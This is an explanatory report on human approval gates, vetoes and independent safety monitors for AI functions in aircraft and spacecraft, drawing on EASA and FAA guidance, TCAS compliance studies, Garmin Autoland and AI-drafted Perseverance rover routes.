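# Human approval and independent safety monitors for AI in aircraft and spacecraft

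## Who decides in aircraft and spacecraft, and what AI changes

Aircraft and spacecraft have carried automatic controls for decades. Autopilots hold a heading, and satellites keep their solar panels pointed at the Sun unsupervised. Artificial intelligence adds software that proposes, and sometimes carries out, decisions that pilots or flight controllers used to make, such as a new route around a storm, an evasive turn or an engine burn. Much of this software learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, and engineers cannot fully assure it with their usual methods. This report calls such software the vehicle's *AI function*.

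Two safeguards, human approval and independent safety monitors, can keep an AI function from acting on its own authority. They matter most for a *consequential action*, one that is hard to undo and can endanger people, the vehicle or the mission. For example, a satellite that fires its engine to change orbit can't recover the propellant, and a burn in the wrong direction may leave too little to correct the mistake.

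An *approval gate* holds a proposed action until an authorised person releases it. If the AI function has planned that burn, for example, the plan waits on a ground controller's screen, and the engine stays off until the controller sends the release.

An *independent constraint layer* is a system that engineers build and assure separately to keep the vehicle within fixed limits, whatever the AI function or the pilot commands. It needs no person involved when it acts. For example, a survey drone's AI function may pick its own route, while a small second computer with its own position receiver compares the drone's location with the edge of the permitted area and turns the drone back before it crosses. The second computer only has to enforce the boundary correctly, so it contains nothing about surveying and cannot judge the quality of a route.

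A gate depends on a person having the time and information to refuse, while a constraint layer depends on somebody having written down the right limit in advance.

### Approving, vetoing and being informed

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for very different arrangements. A useful test is what happens if the person does nothing. If a controller must *approve* an engine burn, the engine stays off. If the controller can only *veto* the burn, the engine fires on schedule. If the system only *informs* the controller, the engine fires whether or not they respond.

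In a busy cockpit, a veto can work very differently from an approval, even if the two look similar in a written description. A veto protects only if the person notices the action, understands it and objects in time. Requiring approval is also risky, because a vehicle that needs an urgent manoeuvre may come to harm while it waits for an answer.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases its classification of AI on the same idea. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval. Under this definition, an AI function that needs a person's approval before it acts has no authority over the action. If it can act unless a person vetoes the action, it has some authority, which the person can take back.

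EASA's table in that paper begins at Level 1. A later paper by EASA (2026), for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, also lists a Level 0 for systems that have no direct contact with the user and no link to a decision. The scale below combines both papers.

| Level | What the AI function does | The person's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | No decision at stake | Automated data processing |
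| 1A | Adds to the information a person sees | Full | A prediction on a display |
| 1B | Supports a person's choice | Full | A suggested radio frequency, which the pilot confirms or changes |
| 2A | Acts under a person's direction | Full | An automatic landing that the pilot can break off |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision, sharing tasks with a person | Partial | A virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew |
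| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person as safeguard | Limited, after an alert | A drone fleet whose operator can end one drone's flight |
| 3B | Decides and acts alone | None | An operation without a human user |

The levels do not correspond neatly to approving, vetoing and being informed. Level 2A includes an assistant that configures the aircraft for an approach after the pilot has decided on it, which is approval. It also includes an AI function that decides at the last moment to continue an automatic landing, while the pilot keeps the power to go around, which is a veto. EASA describes the person's authority as full in both cases. Knowing that a system is Level 2A is therefore not enough to know what happens if the pilot stays silent.

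The level is also fixed at design time. EASA assigns it according to the system's highest capability, so a virtual co-pilot stays at Level 2B even on a flight where it only reads out checklists.

### How aviation sets its safety targets

How much protection an action needs depends on how bad the outcome could be. The US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains the agency's method for large aeroplanes. Engineers list the ways each function could fail, judge the worst effect of each failure and look up how rare that failure must be. The probability limits are averages per flight hour and are approximate, given to an order of magnitude.

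| Severity | Typical effect | Roughly how rare it must be, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

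The one-in-a-billion figure has a surprisingly rough origin. In the 1960s the British authorities who were certifying Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems. That gave a ceiling of one in ten million hours for all system failures together. Analysing every hazard to check the total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally:

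10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

So the figure applies to each catastrophic failure condition, not to the accident rate of the whole aircraft. Meeting it is not enough, because the FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and it treats any set of failures that engineers cannot show to be independent as a single failure. If one frozen sensor can cause errors in both an AI function and its safeguard, that is a *common-cause failure*, and the two count as one line of defence.

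Numbers of this kind suit parts that wear out. Software fails because of mistakes in it, and EASA notes that safety assessments do not quantify its reliability as such. Engineers also can't test every state of a complex system, so they rely on *development assurance*, a disciplined process for finding errors in requirements, design and code, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm. The industry grades that rigour in *design assurance levels*. Level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor failures, and E for those with no effect on safety.

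The safety analysis assigns the pilot neither a failure probability nor an assurance level. The FAA does not consider it feasible at present to quantify the probability of crew error. Instead, if specialists judge that a crew will recognise a warning and that responding won't overload them, the analysis may assume that the crew carries out the response. The FAA expects engineers to consult pilots and human-factors experts, and in complex cases to confirm the judgement in a simulator or in flight. But a designer who relies on a pilot to catch an AI function's mistakes still depends on a judgement about people, and has no pilot failure rate to put into the one-in-a-billion calculation.

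### Why a trained network escapes the usual checks

Certifying conventional software involves tracing each requirement through to code and tests. Suppose a requirement states that an alarm must sound if the aircraft descends below 500 feet with its wheels up. Engineers break this down into detailed requirements, a programmer writes code for each one, and testers show that the code meets them. A reviewer can also ask which requirement any line of code serves, and a line that serves none needs an explanation. Certification also covers what the software does when equipment fails or a sensor delivers bad data, as Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes.

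Now suppose the requirement is to recognise a runway through haze. Engineers collect labelled images, and a training program adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the network's answers match the labels. No particular weight deals with haze, so a reviewer could read the whole training program and every weight without finding where the requirement became an instruction. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares aviation certification with the governance of AI, says the link between requirement and implementation breaks here because the training process and the weights replace source code, and the requirements document specifies neither. The paper cites an earlier study of neural networks in aviation, which called this link "statistical rather than deterministic".

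According to the same paper, randomness is also to blame, since some AI models can give different answers to identical inputs. That is true of language models that choose their words partly by chance, but randomness is a separate problem from traceability. A vision network with frozen weights and no random step can return the same answer to the same image every time and still be untraceable. Engineers lack a reason, derived from the requirements, to expect the right answer on an image that nobody tested. Retraining on new data makes this worse because it changes the weights, so engineers must reassess how much of the old evidence still applies.

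*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have shown machine learning to be compatible with conventional assurance up to level C for selected uses, such as reading runway signs. Above that level, the standard methods are not sufficient. EASA initially set the same limit, refusing learned components at levels A and B and accepting those trained without labelled examples only at level D.

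### Putting something simpler in charge

Some of the functions for which AI might be most useful, such as steering away from another aircraft, could kill everyone on board if they failed. There is no accepted way to assure a neural network to the standard these functions require. Designers can, however, keep the network and give final authority to a system simple enough to check.

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) traces this to an established arrangement in conventional avionics. A simple monitor built to level A watches a complex function built to level C and can cut off the function's output. If the aircraft cannot do without the function, engineers add a simple backup to take over. When applied to AI, this arrangement is called *run-time assurance*. The demanding part of the safety argument then moves from the network, which engineers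 cannot trace, to a small program that they can.

Collision avoidance is an unusually clear case in which an AI's decisions can be checked. ACAS X, a family of systems that advise pilots or drones how to avoid other aircraft, takes its advice from precomputed tables. Christensen and colleagues put the raw tables at hundreds of gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can compress the tables, but it gets some entries wrong, and a wrong entry could send an aircraft towards the other one. Working with simplified, open-source versions of the problem, the team compared the network with the original table at every point on a grid of possible encounters and stored the correct advice wherever the network was wrong. In service, the software checks these corrections first and uses the network only if the encounter is not among them.

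In the best designs, the network was right for at least 97% of the data, and the network and list together were right at every grid point. Real encounters also fall between grid points, where the guarantee needs a further argument. The larger limitation is that the method needs a complete table of right answers, which exists for collision avoidance but not for recognising a runway through haze.

Where no such table exists, the monitor has to check the AI function's behaviour against some simpler standard, and Fenn and colleagues are cautious about how far this can go. For a level A safeguard around a learned function, current practice would require the function itself to reach level C, and the safeguard to detect every relevant failure under all operating conditions and keep working whatever the function does. They think isolating the two could achieve the last requirement, but find it unclear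 whether anyone can meet the others. A check that an output lies within a sensible range is easy to verify but may miss an answer that is plausible and wrong. A more sophisticated monitor would catch more, but it may need machine learning of its own, which would raise the same assurance problem as the function it monitors.

The approach therefore works best where people can define the danger with a few measurable quantities, such as height above the ground or distance from a boundary, and much less well where the danger is hard to recognise.

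### Where AI stands in late 2026

In airliners, AI is mostly advisory. According to Military Aerospace, it supports commercial operations but has yet to move into safety-critical roles. EASA expects the next uses to be "incremental rather than dramatic", and lists assistance to aircrew and air traffic controllers, drone operations and predictive maintenance among the applications being explored. In June, however, EASA (2026) put out for comment a third issue of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3, where the human user may be at a remote site or absent.

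Spacecraft operators have had to delegate more to onboard software because of distance. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so nobody on Earth can veto a rover's individual movements as they happen. NASA's rovers use onboard software to steer around rocks, within plans that people on Earth approved and sent beforehand.

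## How a pilot approves or refuses an AI's proposed action

A pilot can approve an action proposed by Merlin Pilot, a system that the Boston company Merlin is developing to fly existing types of aircraft, by saying one word. *AI is learning to fly airplanes*, by CNN's Pete Muntean, describes a demonstration flight in Rhode Island in May 2026. A mock air traffic controller radioed an instruction to a small Cessna Caravan, software interpreted the speech, and a computerised voice answered over the radio. The test pilot, who was not touching the controls, said "Authorize", and the aircraft began turning to a new course.

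### The steps between an instruction and a turn

Pilot approval involves several steps, and each can fail while the others work. The software forms a proposal, holds it, shows it to the pilot, receives an approval or refusal, and carries out what the pilot approved. If the proposal goes out of date before the last step, the software has to cancel it. Merlin's *BAA Call 003 Final Report* (2023), written under a contract with the FAA, covers 18 flights in Alaska with an earlier version of the system and illustrates the difficulties.

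Forming the right proposal is hard partly because most radio traffic is irrelevant. On twelve of the flights, the system detected 4,102 transmissions. Only 453 were for Merlin's aircraft, and only 37 of those called for a change of speed, height or course. One controller called Merlin's Caravan a Navajo, a different type, before correcting the name. Another told it to follow a second Caravan. The software also needs accurate information about its own aircraft. Before one attempted takeoff, the navigation unit had not aligned properly and gave the wrong heading. A turn calculated from that heading could have been wrong even if the software had understood every word.

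While the proposal awaits the pilot's decision, no command may reach the flight controls by another route, even if the display crashes or the software restarts. Delay also matters because the aircraft keeps moving, covering three nautical miles a minute at 180 knots. If the computerised voice has already accepted the instruction over the radio, the controller will expect the turn and may direct other traffic accordingly. So either the reply must also wait for the pilot, or a refusal must prompt a second call to the controller.

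The pilot then needs to see what the aircraft will do, why, and what the software is unsure of. In Alaska, a pop-up showed each command the system recognised, and a separate tablet showed a rolling transcript of the radio. A pilot could compare the two, but both came from the same speech software, so a misheard number could appear in both. The pilot's own hearing was a better check, which makes radio instructions fairly easy to approve or refuse. If an AI function proposes a turn because of something in a camera image, and the pilot can see only haze, the pilot may have nothing to check the proposal against.

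An approval must come from someone authorized to give it and apply to one specific proposal. If a heading change and an altitude change are both awaiting approval, a reply of "Authorize" alone could approve the wrong one. Refusing should be as easy as approving, and should leave the aircraft doing something the pilot expects. Even a well-designed approval process can fail because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequately checking it against other information.

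Once the pilot approves an action, the aircraft should do exactly what the pilot agreed to, and the pilot should still be able to stop it, because the approval may have been based on wrong information. Merlin's pilots took over on two of the 41 landings, both times because of crosswind. On one of them, the airport's automatic weather station had reported a crosswind of less than one knot. The crew judged the aircraft's drift unacceptable at ten feet above the ground, and they estimated after landing that the crosswind had been about 15 knots.

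Cancelling matters because instructions change. The Alaskan transcripts include a controller who withdrew a takeoff clearance and sent the aircraft off the runway, and another who corrected a taxi instruction halfway through. Some instructions were to be carried out ten or twenty minutes later. A proposal therefore needs an expiry time or condition, and a new instruction on the same matter should remove the old one from the screen. A pilot may approve a proposal just as the situation changes, so the software has to check, after the approval and before it moves the controls, that the proposal is still valid.

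Merlin's system can now turn spoken instructions about heading, altitude and airspeed into flight-control commands, according to AVweb's *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification* (2026). AIN's *Merlin Clears a Certification Hurdle for AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that New Zealand's aviation authority has accepted the test evidence for the flight control computer and the communication system, one stage short of final compliance. For the machine learning that interprets speech, the authority and Merlin have so far agreed only on what evidence Merlin must supply. A competitor, Reliable Robotics, avoids having to certify speech interpretation by leaving radio calls to a person on the ground.

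### Advisers that leave the action to the pilot

Some cockpit AI takes no action that a pilot would need to approve. FOR-DEC AI, from Kairós Aeroespacial, organises information for the crew, compares their options and points out uncertainty. It was a finalist in an EASA competition in September 2026. "The pilot remains the decision-maker," the company said, according to AVweb.

An adviser like this issues no commands, so none can take effect before the pilot approves. The pilot has to carry out the chosen option, which takes longer than approving it with a word but gives the pilot another chance to notice that something is wrong. The advice can still mislead. If the software leaves out the best airport for a diversion, a busy crew may never consider it.

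The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which gives pilots much more urgent advice, entered full-time airline service in the United States in 1990. It follows rules that engineers wrote and uses no machine learning, but it also leaves the pilot to act on its advice.

The FAA's introductory booklet on TCAS II, the version that airliners carry, explains how it works. The equipment exchanges signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft, independently of controllers on the ground, and tracks their distance and height. It then estimates the time left until the two aircraft are closest:

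time to closest approach ≈ distance ÷ closing speed.

Two aircraft five nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots would meet in about 25 seconds. TCAS also calculates how long they will take to reach the same altitude. It uses fixed distances as well, because an aircraft closing very slowly could otherwise come dangerously near without triggering an alert.

TCAS II first issues a *traffic advisory*, which prompts the pilot to look for the other aircraft and prepare to act. If the danger continues, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb, descend, level off or otherwise control vertical speed. When both aircraft have TCAS II, the units coordinate so that the crews do not both climb. On most aircraft, the maneuver happens only if the pilot acts, as with an approval gate.

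### When an approval takes too long

A gate can work only if everything fits into the time before the hazard:

noticing + judging + acting + manoeuvring ≤ time to the hazard.

The designers of the collision-avoidance system TCAS assume that a pilot starts to respond to its instruction within five seconds and accelerates at a quarter of the force of gravity until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. An aircraft in level flight needs 3.1 seconds to reach that rate, according to a calculation in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a study for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL.

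Suppose two aircraft are at the same height, between 5,000 and 10,000 feet. TCAS issues a resolution advisory about 25 seconds before they are closest, and the target is 350 feet of vertical separation. If one aircraft stays level, the other gains about 39 feet while accelerating into a climb, then covers the remaining 311 feet at 25 feet per second in a little over 12 seconds. The whole manoeuvre takes about 16 seconds, which leaves the pilot about nine seconds to start it. If the pilot responds in the expected five seconds, about four are left over.

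The table repeats this calculation for each height band. The first three columns of figures come from the FAA, and the last two are the results for this deliberately difficult case.

| Height | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory | Target separation | Manoeuvre takes | Left for the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 ft above ground | 25 s | 15 s | 300 ft | 14 s | 1 s |
| 2,350–5,000 ft | 30 s | 20 s | 300 ft | 14 s | 6 s |
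| 5,000–10,000 ft | 40 s | 25 s | 350 ft | 16 s | 9 s |
| 10,000–20,000 ft | 45 s | 30 s | 400 ft | 18 s | 12 s |
| 20,000–42,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s | 600 ft | 26 s | 9 s |
| Above 42,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s | 700 ft | 30 s | 5 s |

In the lowest band, a pilot who takes five seconds to respond gains only about 210 of the 300 feet. Below roughly 1,000 feet, TCAS gives no resolution advisories. Most real encounters are easier because the aircraft usually start with some vertical separation. TCAS can also strengthen its advice if the first manoeuvre is not enough.

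Suppose an AI function proposes the escape manoeuvre, and the pilot has to read the proposal, compare it with the traffic display and approve it. If that takes ten seconds, approval is too slow in every band except 10,000 to 20,000 feet. Pilots have more time to approve a route around a storm. An airliner flying at 450 knots towards a storm 75 nautical miles ahead would reach it in ten minutes, so the pilot can spend a minute or two on the proposal and even ask the controller about it.

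If waiting for the pilot's approval takes too long, a designer could give the warning earlier. But the FAA notes that longer warning times risk more unnecessary alerts, because many aircraft that seem to be converging would have turned or levelled off anyway. The designer could instead obtain approval in advance for a certain kind of manoeuvre, or let the machine act while the pilot keeps a veto.

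An approval step should not be kept if the pilot cannot use it. In the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong points out that a person can be formally responsible for an outcome without having the time, information or technical means to control it. Yi proposes that regulators and operators specify which decisions need a person's confirmation and which emergency decisions a system may take alone, with a review afterwards.

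### How often pilots follow TCAS

Pilots often fail to meet the assumed five-second response. Michalski and Drozdowski used a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. They examined 1,176 initial resolution advisories that lasted at least eight seconds but could not assess one type, which made up about an eighth of the total.

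The result depends heavily on the measurement method. Under a strict method, which checked whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed after eight seconds, only 38% of responses were correct. But the designers expect five seconds of reaction and 3.1 seconds of acceleration, slightly more than eight in total, so this method can mark a pilot wrong for doing exactly what they expect. A second method gave credit for a manoeuvre that was on course to reach the required speed. By that measure, 55% of responses were correct after eight seconds, and another 31% were in the right direction but too weak.

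The two methods differ even more on dangerous mistakes. The strict one classified 34% of responses as opposite to the advice, and the second only 1%. Much of the gap comes from aircraft that were climbing or descending fast when TCAS told the crew to level off. Eight seconds later, some were still climbing or descending, although the pilot was already reducing their vertical speed. The authors suspect that the strict method counts too many opposite responses, and the 1% figure seems closer to what people normally mean by flying the wrong way.

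Pilots responded correctly far less often to advice to climb or descend, which demands more of them. Only about a third of these responses were correct, even by the more generous method. Of the 38 aircraft flying level when the advice came, 24 showed no measurable response after eight seconds. Of the 35 crews who had not responded to a "climb" advisory within eight seconds, none was following it correctly four seconds later, though in 13 cases the advisory had already ended.

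In 17 cases where a crew did not respond to advice to climb, the aircraft passed with an average vertical separation of 297 feet, and in one case with 24 feet. The average was 625 feet where crews followed the advice, but there were only two such cases, too few for a reliable comparison. FlightGlobal reported that pilots' and controllers' associations called the trend of non-compliance alarming. An opposite response can be fatal, as in the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, where one crew descended while its TCAS was advising a climb.

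The EUROCONTROL study did not investigate why pilots failed to comply, but training may be part of the reason. *TCAS RA Survey*, an earlier study of unfollowed advisories, reported that training covered the more demanding manoeuvres, such as climbing through the other aircraft's height, only around 30% of the time.

According to the FAA's safety studies, TCAS reduces the number of near mid-air collisions by more than 90%. Even a weak pilot response adds some separation. But the FAA also states that adequate separation depends on pilots responding as the system's design assumes, and the radar data suggest that this assumption is optimistic.

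Saying "Authorize" to approve an AI's proposal is easier than flying a sudden climb by hand in response to TCAS. But the proposal may be unfamiliar and need more thought than a TCAS instruction, which is short, standard and something airline pilots train for. Published TCAS response times are therefore a poor basis for assuming that a pilot could judge a new proposal within five seconds.

### Letting the autopilot respond

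Airbus has automated the response to TCAS advisories on part of its fleet. A traffic advisory arms the automatic mode, and a resolution advisory engages it. If the autopilot is on, it flies the manoeuvre. The pilot can also fly it by hand with guidance on the display, or return to the standard procedure at any time. The aircraft climbs or descends if the pilot does nothing, so the pilot can veto the manoeuvre but doesn't have to approve it.

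All A350s and A380s have the mode. Airbus has installed it by default on A330s since April 2012 and on the A320 family since February 2017, according to its *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*. Older aircraft have been slower to get it, and in September 2021 about a third of A330s and A320-family aircraft were flying with it enabled, according to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*.

The autopilot responds more reliably than a pilot, but it is not designed to be much faster than a good one. It starts the manoeuvre within three to five seconds and accelerates at 0.15 to 0.25 g, which is no better than the standard assumption about how pilots respond. Research for the SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air traffic research partnership, concluded that responses would be more consistent if all aircraft responded automatically.

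The start-up delay also shows why requiring pilot approval would defeat the purpose of this mode. If a pilot took ten seconds to approve and the autopilot took another three to begin, the manoeuvre would start too late in every height band in the table. A veto suits this mode much better, because the traffic advisory gives the crew another 10 to 15 seconds to prepare before the autopilot acts.

Airbus analysed more than 130,000 flights by A350s and A380s and found that crews left the autopilot on in 91% of resolution advisories. This is good evidence that pilots are willing to let the autopilot fly, but we can't infer much from it about whether they would stop it if the advice were wrong.

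In a simulator study, *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), pilots complied fully with the advisories in 68% of runs. Automatic responses increased full compliance overall, but compliance fell sharply when the aircraft had to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Pilots may have overridden this manoeuvre because it seemed to take them towards the other aircraft.

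### What happens when nobody answers

It does no harm if a pilot doesn't respond when the AI proposes a shorter route. But if the cabin has lost pressure and the AI proposes an emergency descent, waiting for approval could kill a crew who are already unconscious. Designers therefore have to decide, for each kind of action, how long the system should wait for an answer and what it should do if none comes.

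Emergency autoland systems can take control without a pilot's approval if the pilot stops responding. Garmin Autoland, the first certified system, takes full control when someone activates it, or automatically if the pilot becomes unresponsive, for example from lack of oxygen, according to AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado* (2025). It can choose an airport, make radio calls, and fly the approach and landing.

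Garmin Autoland's first documented use in a real emergency was on December 20, 2025. A twin-engine Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, when it rapidly lost cabin pressure. FLYING's *Garmin Autoland passes first real world test* gives the aircraft's altitude as 23,000 feet. The system activated automatically and landed the aircraft safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

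Early accounts left the cause of the emergency unclear. In an update, heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reported that both pilots had put on oxygen masks, stayed conscious, and chosen to leave the system in control. FLYING attributes their choice to the complex flying conditions.

The flight showed that the system could handle a real emergency from activation to landing, but two people on board could have taken over. That made it closer to a test of a veto than of a rescue without a pilot. The automated radio calls also reported "pilot incapacitation", according to Particle.news' *Garmin Autoland Executes First Real‑World Emergency Landing on King Air in Colorado*, although the crew was not incapacitated.

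A pilot who doesn't respond may be unconscious, or may be busy with an oxygen mask. If the system mistakes a busy pilot for an unconscious one, the result is usually an unwanted diversion, provided the pilot can easily cancel it. If it fails to take over from an unconscious pilot, everyone on board could die. This is a strong argument for having the system take over after a fairly short silence and making the takeover easy to reverse.

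A system can also respond in stages. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* describes trials of the European DARWIN project's digital co-pilot in which pilots acted out medical problems in a small Pipistrel Panthera. When a pilot simulated drowsiness, the system issued several levels of alerts and gradually took over tasks, while simulated incapacitation triggered the emergency landing procedure. Because the pilots were acting, the trials could not establish how reliably the system would recognise a pilot who was really falling asleep.

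## How AI-made plans are approved before a spacecraft carries them out

Spacecraft controllers usually have hours or days to approve an AI's plan, whereas a pilot may have only seconds to approve an AI's proposal. But the controllers cannot see the spacecraft, and their measurements may already be out of date, so they put the plan through several checks on the ground and transmit it only after it has passed them all.

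### From a draft to a command

An AI function on the ground might propose an engine burn to raise a satellite's orbit, giving a start time, a direction and a duration. Software compares this plan with the mission's *flight rules*, which are limits that engineers set in advance. One rule might forbid pointing a camera within 30 degrees of the Sun, and another might forbid a burn when the battery is less than half full. This check is quick, but it catches only the dangers that the engineers anticipated and wrote rules for.

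Controllers then run the commands in a simulator, which can reveal problems that arise only when commands are combined. For example, the turns before and after the burn might each be harmless, but together they could keep the solar panels out of sunlight for longer than the battery lasts. Specialists also review the plan and can judge whether the satellite should make the burn at all, which a simulator can't determine.

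Finally, an authorized person approves one exact version of the plan, and a ground station transmits it. If anyone edits the plan after the simulation, the team has to run the simulation again because the earlier result no longer describes what the spacecraft will do.

The European Space Agency, national agencies and industry write common standards through the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS). Its ground-operations standard, ECSS (2008), treats producing the operations data, validating them and executing the operations as separate stages. A newer standard, ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025), covers uncrewed spacecraft, and each mission adapts it to its needs. It requires the spacecraft to reject an invalid command before passing it on to any equipment, and controllers must be able to verify whether the spacecraft accepted and executed the others. The spacecraft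 may also check that the sender was authorised to issue the command. A correctly formatted command from an authorised sender would pass these checks even if it fired the engine in the wrong direction.

Many commands wait in an onboard schedule until a set time. ECSS still treats the ground as their source when the spacecraft releases them, even days later. Once the plan is on board, controllers can therefore only veto it.

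### Why dangerous commands come in two parts

ECSS requires at least two separate command actions for any function that could permanently damage the mission if it ran at the wrong time. For example, spacecraft often use small explosive charges to release parts such as folded solar panels, and each charge works only once. An "arm" command prepares the charge, and an "execute" or "fire" command sets it off, but only if it is armed.

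The benefit of splitting the command depends on the two parts going wrong independently. Suppose a stray "arm" and a stray "fire" each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring during a mission. If the faults are unrelated, the chance of both is 1 in 100 million. But if a mistaken plan contains both commands, splitting them does not stop the charge from firing.

If an AI function writes "arm" and "fire" into one file and a controller approves the file, the controller has made only one decision, although using two separate commands still protects against corrupted or accidental transmissions. To make a second decision, the controller would have to approve "arm", read the spacecraft's report that it is armed and in the expected condition, and only then approve "fire".

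ECSS applies the same principle to critical data. Controllers load new values into the spacecraft, check what arrived, and send a separate command to use them. A spacecraft's automatic entry into *safe mode*, a minimal state in which it waits for help, also needs protection against being turned off by accident. For instance, controllers might have to send an "unlock" command before the "disable" command.

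The standard also forbids toggle commands, such as "switch the heater to its other state", because their effect depends on what the equipment is doing when the command arrives. If the controllers' information is out of date, the spacecraft could do the opposite of what they approved. A command such as "switch the heater on" is acceptable because it always has the same meaning.

### How Claude's route reached Mars

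On December 8 and 10, 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres along the rim of Jezero Crater on Mars, on routes that Anthropic's AI model Claude had drafted. *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from JPL, the laboratory that operates the rover, describes these as the first AI-planned drives on another world.

Human planners normally study the terrain and mark a route with waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. For the December drives, JPL's engineers gave Claude orbital images, terrain slope data, and knowledge from years of driving rovers. Claude identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, Claude then joined ten-metre segments into a path, revised its draft, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format that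 dates from an earlier Mars mission.

JPL's engineers then ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. JPL says the purpose was to make sure the instructions were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic adds that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. A command can be compatible with the software and still send the rover into soft sand, so the number of variables checked is limited evidence that the route was safe. The hazard prediction matters more for the route's safety, and it can only be as good as the terrain data in the simulation.

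The engineers also reviewed the route themselves and, by Anthropic's account, made only minor changes. At one point the route ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Images from the rover's cameras, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly, and the drivers split that part of the route into shorter segments than Claude had.

The engineers corrected the route using information that Claude lacked. If they had reviewed it using only Claude's orbital images, they might have missed the same detail. JPL states that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description. Neither account makes clear whether the engineers repeated the simulation after their edits.

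Perseverance made the remaining decisions on Mars, and its drivers had no opportunity to approve them. The rover's AutoNav software steers around obstacles between waypoints, using the rover's view of the ground ahead. NASA published an animation of the second drive that shows the paths the rover evaluated, and drivers use such animations afterwards to understand why it chose one path over the others.

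| | What it covered | Information available | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Software compatibility, projected positions, predicted hazards | A model of the rover and terrain | Hazards missing from the model |
| Engineers | Whether the route suited the terrain | Orbital and ground-level images | Hazards hidden in both, or overlooked |
| Rover | The path between waypoints | Its own cameras and sensors | Hazards too far ahead to see |

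### What two drives can show

The drives showed that a general-purpose AI model can use a specialised command language to write a rover route that needs little correction. They also showed that a team can put such a model at the start of an existing approval chain and keep the later checks.

Two successful drives are little evidence of how often Claude's routes would be safe. A planner whose routes failed half the time would still complete two drives in a row one time in four. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one drive in 100 fails, a team would need about 300 similar drives without a failure. Rare failures matter because one can end a mission. In 2009 the Spirit rover became stuck in soft soil, and NASA eventually gave up trying to free it, as Buntz (2026) recounts in *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*.

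On the drives, Perseverance followed routes that people had corrected, and AutoNav steered it around obstacles. Its safe arrival therefore does not show that Claude's original drafts would have been safe. It also does not show that the reviewers would have caught a serious mistake, because no one has reported one in the drafts.

JPL could learn more without risking the rover. It could have Claude plan routes for past drives, compare them with the routes people chose, and record every correction and what would have happened without it. It could also plant errors in some drafts and count how many the reviewers find.

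The engineers estimate that Claude will halve the time they spend planning routes. Anthropic does not say whether this includes the time spent checking Claude's work. If the team uses the saved time to plan more drives, as Anthropic suggests, reviewers will have more routes to check, and the quality of their reviews will matter more.

### What signal delay takes away from the ground

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. Mars is on average 225 million kilometres from Earth, so a signal takes:

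225,000,000 km ÷ 300,000 km/s = 750 seconds, or 12.5 minutes.

A question and its answer take at least 25 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. In December 2025 Mars was much farther away than average, at 362 million kilometres according to Anthropic, which made the delay about 20 minutes each way.

The time limit on a pilot's approval applies here too, with two signal delays added:

signal to Earth + judging + signal back + manoeuvring ≤ time to the hazard.

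Perseverance took two and a half hours to drive 246 metres on December 10, an average of about 1.6 metres per minute. If a controller had seen a dangerous rock in one of the rover's images, the image would already have been 20 minutes old, and a command to stop would have taken another 20 minutes to arrive. Even if the controller had reacted instantly, the rover would have moved about 65 metres in the meantime. With Mars at its average distance from Earth, it would have moved about 40 metres.

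The rover could instead have stopped after each of Claude's ten-metre segments and waited for approval. The 24 stops, of at least 40 minutes each, would have added at least 16 hours to a two-and-a-half-hour drive.

Landing leaves even less time for approval. A spacecraft takes about seven minutes to descend from the top of the Martian atmosphere to the ground. At the average distance between Earth and Mars, controllers would not learn that the descent had begun until more than five minutes after it had ended.

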